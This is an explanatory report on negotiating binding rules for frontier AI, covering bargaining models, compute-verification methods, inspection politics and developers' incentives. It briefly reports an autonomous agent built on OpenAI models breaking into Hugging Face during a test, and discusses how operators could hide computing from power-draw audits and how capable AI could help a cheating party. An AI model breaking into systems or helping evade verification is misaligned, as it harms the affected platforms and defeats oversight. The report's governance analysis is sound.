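# Negotiating binding AI rules: package deals, sequencing and incremental agreement

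## What a binding AI rule is, who negotiates it, and how bargaining works

Governments and AI companies are negotiating rules for the most capable AI systems, including who must test a model before release, who must be told about an accident, which chips may cross a border, and which military decisions a machine may not make by itself. The negotiators can settle these questions in one agreement, take them one at a time, or start with a small commitment and expand it in steps. Diplomats faced the same choice in trade, arms control and environmental treaties long before AI, and economists have studied bargaining mathematically since at least 1950. The AI talks are harder than most because the companies know more about the technology than the governments do, and because the technology changes while the talks go on.

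### Binding rules and voluntary pledges

A binding rule is an obligation in a treaty, law, licence or contract whose breach has legal consequences. Breaking a voluntary pledge has no legal consequences, though a company that does so may lose the public's trust. The accord that President Trump signed in September 2026 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia is voluntary. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), it opened the door to later regulation but consisted mostly of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. No court could fine a signatory for breaking the accord if it dismissed its auditors.

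The legal forms differ in whom they bind. A law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agree to it. The European Union's AI Act requires every developer of general-purpose models that operates in the EU market to document technical details for regulators and publish a summary of its training content. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* reports that fines for non-compliance are a percentage of the company's worldwide turnover. A licence is a permission with conditions, so it binds only those who need the permission. Nvidia needs one from the US government to sell its H200 chip to China. A contract binds only the parties to it. A cloud company could rent computers to a developer on the condition that it undergo an outside safety audit, and could sue if the developer refused.

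A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Signing comes first and creates a weaker obligation. Under the general law of treaties, signatories must not defeat a treaty's purpose before they ratify it. Many governments have signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, but it has not yet taken effect. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the delay, calls this "expressive hard law", a term from the lawyer Mujib Jimoh. The convention has the form of a treaty, but so far it serves mostly as a signal.

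The line between the two kinds is less sharp than the definitions suggest. In October 2026 the EU published its first official technical standard under the AI Act, on quality management for high-risk systems. The standard is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that uses it meets the Act's quality-management requirements, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). A company's own statements can also acquire legal weight it never intended. The same law firm's digest reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. The courts have not decided those cases, but if the states win, public assurances of safety will look much more like binding rules.

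A law with heavy penalties may still bind less than its title implies. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Representative Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill as worded would probably have missed the event that prompted it.

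### Three kinds of negotiation

Developers can negotiate with one another. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, may each want to test for longer before a release and choose not to only because they expect their rivals to test for less time. All of them could then gain from a common rule. Industry-wide discussion of the speed of AI development took off in the autumn of 2026, according to AP. Developers would need a contract to make a rule binding, but competition law restricts what rivals may agree about when and what they sell, and a contract would not bind a developer that stays out of it.

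Developers also negotiate with governments. A legislature can pass a law without any company's agreement, but companies can lobby, withhold information or leave a market, and they want things that only a government can give. In the United States, the main one is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reported in December on a Washington panel where Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued for one consistent national standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposed a proposal to bar state rules for three years, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

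The third negotiation is between states. No legislature has authority over them, so a state is bound only by obligations it consents to, and the others can punish a breach mainly by withholding their own compliance or retaliating in other areas. The Council of Europe convention would set up a conference of its members to interpret the text and follow its application, but according to Portfolio, this body would not be a court and could not impose sanctions.

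Other states are demanding much more than the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have offered. In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched a declaration, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They asked for mandatory testing with outside review, for governments to report serious incidents to one another, and for the United Nations to consider a body that could set standards and verify compliance. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. After its own debate on AI in European institutions, the European Parliament called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, in a resolution that passed by 405 votes to 133, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. Both texts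 are opening positions that impose no obligations.

The three negotiations constrain one another. Private companies own most frontier models, and a treaty puts no duty on a company until a state does so. When the EU ratified the Council of Europe convention, it declared that it would apply the convention's obligations to private companies through the AI Act. Norway declared on signing that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, but named no particular law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records both declarations. A government with no domestic law that binds companies has less to offer other governments. International negotiations can also affect domestic ones. Trump resists limits on American developers partly because he regards the industry as critical to global competition, so a credible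 promise from China might change what Washington would accept at home.

### Reservation value, surplus and the range of possible deals

Suppose that a government, A, wants a developer, B, to accept outside testing of every new model. Measured in a common unit, the rule is worth 10 to A, and B would lose 6 by accepting it. B will not agree unless A compensates it, perhaps with money or faster permits for data centres. B's reservation value, the worst deal it would accept, is compensation of 6, and A's is compensation of 10. Any compensation between 6 and 10 leaves both at least as well off as before.

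The surplus is what the parties together gain from a deal compared with no deal, here 10 − 6 = 4. If A pays B *p*, A gains 10 − *p* and B gains *p* − 6. These gains always add up to 4, so the payment divides the surplus without changing its size. If the rule cost B 11, there would be no surplus, and even skilled negotiators could not find a payment that both would accept.

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash asked which point in the range reasonable parties would choose. He set out a few conditions that a fair solution should meet, among them that the parties waste nothing and that identical parties receive identical gains. The only rule that satisfies them all is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two gains. Here the product is (10 − *p*)(*p* − 6), which is largest at *p* = 8, where each side gains 2. Nash measured gains from what each party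 would have without a deal, so a change in either party's alternative moves the price.

| Situation | Least B accepts | Most A pays | Surplus | Nash's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal leaves both where they are | 6 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| A already has a voluntary pledge worth 3 to it | 6 | 7 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Without a deal, state laws would cost B 2 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 7 |

The second row applies to the September accord. A government that thinks voluntary audits already give it much of what it wants has little reason to make concessions for a binding rule, so a small error about the other side's costs can prevent a deal. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what a pledge is worth. Senator Elizabeth Warren told AP that the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive showed why Congress must pass laws, which implies that she gives pledges almost no value. In the third row, the deal is assumed to override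 the state laws and so spare B their cost. Lieu used this kind of pressure in November when he asked the industry, in effect, whether it would rather have one federal rule or fifty state ones.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein added time in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). In his model the two sides take turns to make offers, and the surplus is worth less to them with each round of delay. Whoever makes an offer has to concede just enough that the other side does not prefer to wait and make its own. A deal one round later is worth a fraction *a* of its present value to A and a fraction *b* to B. If A makes the first offer, it receives (1 − *b*)/(1 − *ab*) of the surplus. With both fractions at 0.9, A gets about 53 per cent and pays about 7.9. If A is less patient, with *a* at 0.8 and *b* still at 0.9, its share falls to about 36 per cent and it pays about 8.6.

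It is not obvious which side is more impatient in AI negotiations. A government loses by waiting if models outgrow a rule while the legislature debates it. A developer loses if it needs legal certainty before a large investment, or if it expects a less friendly legislature next year. American developers now have that second worry. Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

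Both models assume that each side knows the other's numbers and that both keep the bargain. The first assumption fails whenever a developer can exaggerate its costs. The second fails when there is a commitment problem, meaning that a deal both sides want today collapses because one expects the other to break or reopen it later. For example, if A pays B 8 in advance, B gains 2 by carrying out the tests and 8 by skipping them. A may foresee this and refuse to pay.

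A binding rule is one remedy, but it deters a company only if the expected penalty exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. In the example, B saves 6 by skipping the tests, so a penalty of 10 deters it only if the chance of catching it exceeds 60 per cent, and a penalty of 20 only if that chance exceeds 30 per cent. A law may therefore do little more than a pledge if nobody can verify compliance. The Kill Switch bill would allow penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It covers a system sold to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A full year of the maximum ordinary penalty, $730 million, would exceed that revenue for a company at the threshold, but a company many times larger might find it a tolerable expense.

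Parties who cannot rely on courts can start with a small commitment and enlarge it as each side sees the other comply, an approach called gradualism. A party can also make a conditional commitment, which takes effect only if named others make or keep the same promise. For example, a developer that would accept outside testing but fears losing ground to its rivals could promise to submit to it as soon as they do.

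### Four ways to arrange the issues

The example had one issue. Real talks have many, and the parties have to decide how to join them.

In a package deal, the parties settle several issues together, and no part takes effect until they agree on all of them. US Senate negotiators were discussing a draft of this kind in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would place a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, but also override state AI laws.

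In issue-by-issue bargaining, the parties negotiate and accept or refuse each issue separately. Lieu is taking this approach. He wants Congress to pass the shutdown bill before the end of the year, while he drafts a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

Issue linkage makes agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. For example, the United States could license chip sales to China only for as long as China reported serious AI incidents. One side can impose a link as a threat without the other's consent, whereas a package deal needs both sides to agree. Governments can also say that two issues are not linked. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries' rivalry over AI would not affect their understanding on human control of military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent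 says* (2026).

An early harvest is a part of a larger agenda that the parties sign and bring into effect before they settle the rest. The channel for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September would be an early harvest if it opened while their dispute over chips continued.

### Which rules bind whom in December 2026

The strictest general rules in force are in the EU's AI Act, which binds developers worldwide that do business in the EU, though some of its duties start later. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so developers there answer to a growing set of state laws and to general law such as consumer protection. The Council of Europe convention binds nobody yet. It needs five ratifications, including three from the Council's member states, and by late October only the EU had ratified, out of 21 signatories that include the United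 States but not China. Washington and Beijing have no publicly known binding AI rule between them. They have agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, and Bessent says that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI), and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. The legally binding rules that shape the rivalry are all American. US export controls bind companies that sell advanced chips, and on 16 November, three days before the two presidents met, the Commerce Department extended them to remote access to certain chips and servers.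 Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) records the objections of China's foreign and commerce ministries.

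## Finding out what states can accept

A binding AI rule acceptable to both Washington and Beijing may exist even though they have not agreed on one. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) distinguishes two reasons why states miss bargains that would leave both of them better off. The first is a lack of information. Each state has an incentive to misstate its reservation value, so the other has to guess, and a more generous offer gives up more but is more likely to succeed. The second is a commitment problem, in which at least one state does not trust the other to keep the deal. Powell was writing about war, but talks on AI can fail for the same reasons. A negotiator needs to know which problem they face, because a better offer does little to persuade a government that expects the other side to cheat.

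### Whether a promise would hold

States punish a breach mostly by withdrawing their own compliance, so a rule between them lasts only while each is better off keeping it. Game theorists describe the choice with three payoffs. In each period a state gets *T* if it cheats while the others comply, *R* if everyone complies, and *P* if there is no deal, with *T* > *R* > *P*. Suppose the others discover cheating after *k* periods and then abandon the rule for good. The discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit received a period from now, so a patient government has a *d* close to 1.

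A state that always complies gets a stream worth *R*/(1 − *d*). A state that cheats gets *T* for *k* periods and *P* ever after, which is worth [*T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *P* × *d*ᵏ]/(1 − *d*). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the others discover cheating after one period, *d* must be at least 0.5. If they need four periods, *d* must be at least 0.84, because 0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.5. A government with a *d* of 0.8 would keep the rule if discovery took three periods and break it if discovery took four. Faster detection can therefore keep much less patient governments in compliance.

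In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) derived the same condition in continuous time and showed that lopsided deals are harder to enforce between equally powerful states. Suppose that, in the example, one state gets 4 from compliance and the other gets 2, instead of 3 each. The state that gets 2 now complies only if *d*ᵏ is at least 0.75, which means a *d* of at least 0.93 when discovery takes four periods. The requirement falls if that state has a worse alternative, so a weak state may keep a bad bargain that a strong one would break. If having no deal would leave it with −1 instead of 1, the threshold returns to 0.5.

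The condition assumes that a cheat loses its advantage once the others find out, which is doubtful for AI because a state that secretly trains a powerful model still has the model afterwards. Daley (2026) applied the history of arms control to AI in the essay *Proving the Negative*, and warned that a regime that finds a prohibited training run only after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning. If the copied model raises the cheat's later payoff from 1 to 2, the threshold in the example rises to 0.67, or to 0.90 if discovery takes four periods. If the later payoff is 3 or more, no amount of patience makes compliance worthwhile. A negotiator should therefore prefer obligations whose breach can be detected during training.

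Patience is the hardest quantity in the condition to measure. Fearon lists elections, unstable governments and shifting domestic pressure among the things that affect it, and he uses how long the parties expect an agreement to last as a rough proxy. Behaviour in negotiations is easier to observe. When leaders think nobody could monitor a deal, he expects them to discuss how to make monitoring feasible, to sign vague commitments for political purposes, or not to bargain at all. A government that fights over the exact number in a cap probably expects the cap to bind, while one that readily signs general declarations but will not discuss numbers may not expect to be bound.

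For the same reason, the historical record can mislead. Scholars who study actual negotiations find that fear of cheating seldom dominates them, but governments that fear cheating enough may never start negotiating, which Fearon calls a selection effect. The fact that enforcement was seldom the main concern in past treaty negotiations is therefore weak evidence that it will be easy for AI.

### Why a lasting rule is harder to agree

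Patience makes it easier for states to comply with a deal, but Fearon shows that it can also delay the deal. The longer a rule will last, the more reason each state has to hold out for better terms.

In his model two states both prefer either of two deals to having none, but each prefers a different one. They wait, at a cost, until one gives in. Let *D* be the difference in yearly value between a state's preferred deal and the other, let *r* be the rate at which the states discount the future, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be what each loses per year without a deal. The prize for winning is then *D*/*r*, which grows without limit as *r* approaches zero. If the states do not settle at once, the average wait is

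*D* / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *D*])

where the 1 is the yearly value that a deal creates for the two states together. Fearon's own illustration has *D* = 1, costs of 5 for each state and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. The average wait is one year, and the states settle within the first year about 63 per cent of the time. At a discount rate of 5 per cent the average wait doubles to two years, and the chance of settling in the first year drops to about 39 per cent. Cutting the cost of having no deal from 5 to 1 for each state, with the rate back at 10 per cent, stretches the average wait to five years. These are the slowest outcomes the model allows, and it has others in which one side is likely to concede at the start.

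The result depends heavily on there being only two possible deals. If the parties can split the difference and know each other's values, they agree immediately in standard bargaining models, however patient they are. Fearon concedes that theory allows both quick agreement and long delay if they do not know each other's values. His evidence is also only suggestive, because the cases he compares differ in many ways besides how long an agreement would last. Border disputes and civil wars, where any settlement would last, often drag on for years, while central banks agree quickly on short interventions in currency markets.

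In a second version of the model, each state knows its own cost of having no deal, somewhere between 1 and 2, but not the other's. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a state whose cost is 2 concedes immediately, one whose cost is 1.5 holds out for about four years, and one whose cost is 1.2 holds out for eleven. Any state can claim that it does not need a deal, but only a state that can do without one will wait that long, so the delay reveals its reservation value, the least it will accept.

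A less damaging way to find out what a state can accept is to offer the same rule with an expiry date two years away. Another of Fearon's results is that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will last only a short time. A government that was holding out for better long-term terms therefore has less reason to refuse. One that still refuses, even on terms that favour it, probably sees no benefit in the rule. But the expiry date also weakens the incentive to comply, because states have less future cooperation to lose.

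The two kinds of refusal are hard to tell apart, as early Cold War arms control shows. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials in the 1950s preferred an unconstrained arms race to any conceivable agreement, which would mean there was no surplus to divide. Fearon reads the same record as a contest of endurance. He cites a June 1955 memo in which Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". Dulles thought the race was costly and expected better terms if he waited. A better offer from Moscow might have changed his mind in Fearon's account, but not in Evangelista's.

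### A leader's lead and a follower's fear of a freeze

Dulles expected time to help the United States. A state that expects to lose power relative to another, by contrast, has to worry that the rising state will not honour today's bargain later. Powell argues that a state that is strong now can use its strength to lock in a share of the benefits, so to prevent this the weaker state has to promise it at least as much over the long run. But once the weaker state has grown stronger, it will want better terms. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, the rising state is certain to break its promise, and the strong state, foreseeing this, uses its strength while it still can.

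A made-up example shows why it matters how fast the follower can catch up. Suppose that AI gives two states benefits of 10 a year to divide, and that a benefit next year is worth 0.9 of the same benefit now, so the whole stream is worth 100. If the leader refuses all limits and races ahead, it can secure 7 a year for good, worth 70. The follower gets 2 a year, and the race wastes the remaining 1. The follower expects to catch up in three years, and could then insist on 6 of the 10. Even if it gives the leader everything until then, the deal is worth only about 56 to the leader, less than the 70 from racing, so the leader races. If catching up took ten years, the most the follower could credibly offer would be worth about 79, and a deal would be possible. The break-even catch-up time is between six and seven years.

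The follower may also prefer no deal. A freeze that fixed its share at 3 a year would be worth 30 to it. If it believes that without a deal it would get 3 for three years and 6 from then on, staying out is worth about 52. The leader's belief that it can lock in 7 and the follower's belief that it will soon get 6 cannot both be right, but if both governments act on them, the talks fail because the two disagree about the future.

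Both beliefs are held today. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States has an advantage in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that President Trump said in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins".

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, disputes the pessimistic conclusion. In his model, shifts in power never cause a war if the states can negotiate over the sources of their power. A rising state can reassure a declining one by giving up some of its future strength, for instance by creating a demilitarised zone or abandoning a weapons programme. In AI, the obvious source of future strength is computing power. In the example above, if the follower accepted a limit on new data centres that delayed parity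 from three years to seven, the leader would gain more from a deal than from racing. The follower would want something in return for staying behind longer. Chadefaux also assumes that each state knows what the other is doing, so his solution depends on how well the leader can check the follower's data centres.

Rules that don't limit anyone's progress avoid part of the problem. Daley's main example is a US–Chinese rule that would require each side to declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, without capping what either builds. He thinks this bargain is most plausible when neither government can be sure that a temporary lead would last. A country that expects to stay ahead permanently would give up surprise by agreeing and gain little.

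Proposing different kinds of limit can help a negotiator tell these fears apart. A common ceiling at the leader's present level would let the follower catch up, which the leader fears, while freezing each state at its current level would preserve the gap, which the follower fears. A government's ranking of the two shows which way it expects the balance to move, and a ranking is harder to fake than a general statement of goodwill. A government that rejects both but accepts advance notice still has something to trade.

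### Which AI obligations others can check

Both the compliance condition and Chadefaux's remedy depend on detection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides detection into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared computing followed the rules and that the state is not running large amounts of undeclared computing elsewhere. The analysis covers only activity that uses thousands of specialised AI chips for months, so it does not apply to rules about small models or ordinary users.

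Baker and colleagues found six largely independent sources of evidence. Security features inside the chips could log what the chips did. Devices attached to a cluster could copy the data that passes between chips, or measure physical signs such as power use. The other three sources are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These methods, which rely on people, are closest to ready, but their strength depends on how many insiders know about a violation and how loyal those insiders are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the chip-based and device-based methods until research makes substantial progress.

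Power readings are the easiest physical evidence to collect. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much hidden computation these readings can rule out, using Nvidia's A100 chips and assuming an operator who was trying to deceive the auditor. In the worst case, an auditor with only a power trace could not rule out hidden computation equal to 1.16 times the machines' declared capacity. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. When the auditor could also re-run the declared work, and under the tightest restrictions on the operator, the undetectable amount fell to 0.059 times declared capacity.

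Recording a cluster's data traffic would give auditors more raw evidence of what the cluster computed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to do this, but does not cover how to find undeclared clusters.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used how many chips. Software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in tests where operators cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Meters built into chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. Ansari also notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied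 on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical check.

| Obligation | What inspectors must establish | Position in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Declare all large data centres | No cluster of thousands of chips runs in secret | Heat imaging, electricity data and intelligence can find large sites; chips spread across many places are harder to find |
| Stay under a computing limit at declared sites | How much computation ran | Power readings alone are weak; re-running the work narrows the gap; meters inside chips are years away |
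| Test a model before wide release | The tested model is the one in use, and the results are genuine | Designs exist, but states could probably still evade the technical checks |
| Keep humans in control of military decisions | How software and commanders behave inside secret units | Mostly insiders and intelligence |

The last row is an inference from what the methods measure. For example, a power meter can show that a machine is busy but not who approved a strike.

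Remaining uncertainty about compliance can push negotiators toward strict demands. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require continuous on-site checks at declared clusters and make owners switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not adequately verify. Few governments would accept that rule for machines that also run hospitals or intelligence work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that it may be very difficult to build checks that still work when highly capable AI systems are helping the cheating party. Research on some of the mechanisms it lists would need to begin early for them to be ready in time.

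### When the inspection is the threat

An auditor who re-runs a laboratory's work needs access to that work, which may be the laboratory's most valuable secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this kind of exposure is the main obstacle to arms control. Fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, they say, because a state can nearly always prove its compliance by letting inspectors in, and its refusal to do so still has to be explained.

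In their model one state, B, might arm secretly and another, A, watches for signs of it. They first ask when a deal can work without inspections, with A relying on satellites and spies. With the letters changed to suit the notation here, their condition is

*d* × [*q* + *t*(1 − *q*)] × *S* ≥ *d* × *q* × *G* − *c*

Here *q* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *t* is the chance that A notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the surplus from the deal, *G* is what B gains by succeeding instead of being punished, and *c* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward that B puts at risk, and the right side is what it hopes to win. Suppose that *d* = 0.95, *S* = 4, *G* = 10 and *c* = 0.1. If the programme has a 10 per cent chance of success per period, A needs only a 14 per cent chance of noticing it. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, A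 needs about 34 per cent. States must therefore watch a rival more closely if it could reach a decisive capability in secret more quickly.

If satellites and spies can't show whether B is complying, B can allow inspections. But inspections also reveal facts unrelated to the rule, such as the layout of a base or the state of B's reserves. With enough access, A would learn so much that it would do better to attack or out-arm B than to keep the deal, so B will not allow that much. A deal therefore needs enough access to expose cheating without putting B at this risk. Coe and Vaynman prove that such a level of access always exists when inspections reveal nothing of military value.

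They test the argument on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not aircraft or armies, which would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspectors partly because they would have discovered how little war material it had. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that hid his weapons programmes. The same office guarded him, and Washington was backing attempts to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, but senior American officials read the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

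Negotiations on the 1987 treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles ended better. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept them at its own sites. A later proposal opened a single production facility, where a sensor would show only whether a departing missile was of the banned type. The Soviet leadership meanwhile decided that its military's objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting the country. Both governments came to see inspections as tolerable and signed the treaty.

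Fearon gives verification less weight in the same history. He accepts that monitoring problems blocked some serious bargaining before reconnaissance satellites arrived in the early 1960s. But he argues that in the 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defence, the two sides mainly disputed who would give way on numbers, and that the US military often complained about monitoring when its real objection was to the terms. Coe and Vaynman chose cases that vary in period and type of weapon, which helps, but three settings are too few to show how often secrecy is the true reason for a refusal.

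The missile talks suggest that a government demanding intrusive inspections should first work out what the same inspectors would see at its own sites. If it would refuse them, its demand is a poor guide to what it needs. If the other side refuses intrusive inspections, the negotiator can offer a narrower one that checks only compliance. A government that was protecting secrets is then likely to become more flexible, while one that disliked the terms will probably find a new objection.

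AI clusters are awkward to inspect because the same machines may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Daley notes that inspectors who count chips and study network traffic could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues more generally that technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage, so it does not always make agreement easier. Daley adds that states must consider what rivals could later extract from stored data with better AI.

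Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that ease the problem: a trusted third party that reports only whether a state complied, sensors good enough to make inspections unnecessary, and open societies, which outsiders can watch more easily. Each has limits for AI. A rival may infiltrate the third party, as the CIA reportedly did with the inspection teams in Iraq, and satellites can find a data centre but cannot show what it computes. Daley asks for checks whose output the inspected state can audit, so that it knows what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He says it is still conjecture whether anyone can build such checks to work against a determined state.

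### Who has to approve at home

A government may accept a rule in negotiations and then fail to get it ratified. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. Neither party comes close to 67 seats, so a treaty needs votes from both. The reservation value that matters is therefore roughly that of the 67th most favourable senator, who may want much more than the president does.

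Disagreement over inspections helped narrow the 1963 nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban needed on-site inspections. According to Daley, Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and Fearon notes that US senators demanded on-site monitoring of a complete ban. The treaty signed that summer left out underground tests, so it needed no inspectors.

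The numbers three and seven had not come from technical measurement. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, argues that politicians decide how much uncertainty is tolerable, and that opponents can exploit whatever remains. Critics of a complete ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could choose the most alarming ones. A limit on AI training would invite similar arguments about runs split among many sites, or about algorithms that get more from less computing. Meeting each demand for more certainty requires more intrusive inspection, which the other government is less likely to accept.

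A negotiator can find out early what it will take to win the necessary votes by asking sceptical senators which violation the system must detect, how quickly, and with what probability. The negotiator can then take their answers into the talks. A senator who will not name any standard probably cannot be won over. Daley also recommends joint technical tests before positions harden, using threat models both sides have agreed in advance. An international group of scientists did this for the later comprehensive test ban, but it took two decades, and he doubts that AI allows that much time.

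States without competitive elections have domestic obstacles too. The Soviet military resisted missile inspections for years until the political leadership overruled it. Outsiders have trouble seeing such disputes, so an American negotiator may know that a treaty needs 67 Senate votes but have little idea which agency in Beijing could block a rule.

A president can make an executive agreement without the Senate's consent, but a successor can usually abandon it more easily than a treaty. A foreign government that expects the agreement to last only until the next election has less reason to comply and, by Fearon's argument, less reason to bargain hard over the terms.

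## Finding out what developers can accept

A treaty on AI would mostly limit what private companies do, so a government needs to know what its own developers can accept before it promises anything abroad. Developers' public statements are hard to interpret, because some developers ask for strict rules but decline to be the only ones following them.

### Wanting a rule without going first

Suppose a developer could hold back its next model until it has stronger safeguards. If it waits alone, it loses customers worth 4 units to its rivals, and the lower risk of a disaster is worth only 1 to it because the rivals' models are as dangerous as before. If every rival has to wait too, it loses customers worth only 1, and the risk falls much further, which is worth 5. The developer loses 3 by acting alone and gains 4 from a common rule, so it can sincerely lobby for a law requiring the delay while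 releasing its own models on schedule.

Most real rules cover only some rivals. If cost and benefit change linearly with the share *s* of rivals that the rule covers, the developer's net gain is 7*s* − 3, which is positive when *s* is above about 43 per cent. But a single fast rival outside the rule could take most of the customers, and the required share would then be much higher.

A developer that cared nothing about safety might behave the same way. If the testing a law requires costs it 1 and drives out smaller firms whose customers are worth 3 to it, it gains 2 from the law. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion essay, makes this charge against Anthropic and its chief executive, arguing that only rich, established companies could bear the burdens he proposes. A negotiator can tell the two motives apart by offering a version of the law that exempts small developers.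 The exemption removes most of the gain from shutting them out and sacrifices little safety as long as small firms do not train the most capable models.

### What Anthropic will promise alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is the most detailed public statement of one company's limits. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the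 AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that the old policy presented some of these industry-wide recommendations as promises Anthropic made alone.

The policy covers four dangerous capabilities, and the gap between plan and recommendation differs among them.

| What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for every developer | Does it expect to meet the recommendation alone? |
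|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its present filters, access controls and security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Yes, without a guarantee |
| Help expert teams make new and far deadlier weapons | Apply the same protections to more uses and warn policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with much tighter security | It states no such expectation |
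| Sabotage the organisations that rely on it | Report on capabilities, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that the model will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Yes, without a guarantee |
| Do the work of large, top-tier research teams | Ambitious security research, full logs of AI development, outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, company insiders and the model's own goals | It makes no guarantee |

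For a negotiator, this is close to a list of reservation values. A law requiring the measures against known weapons would probably be a small burden on Anthropic, since it expects to take them anyway. Rules on automated research would be a heavy burden unless they also bound its rivals. Anthropic adds that developers under a credible common regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A rule covering many developers would then be easier for each company to obey than a rule covering few, because each company would have fewer potential thieves to defend against.

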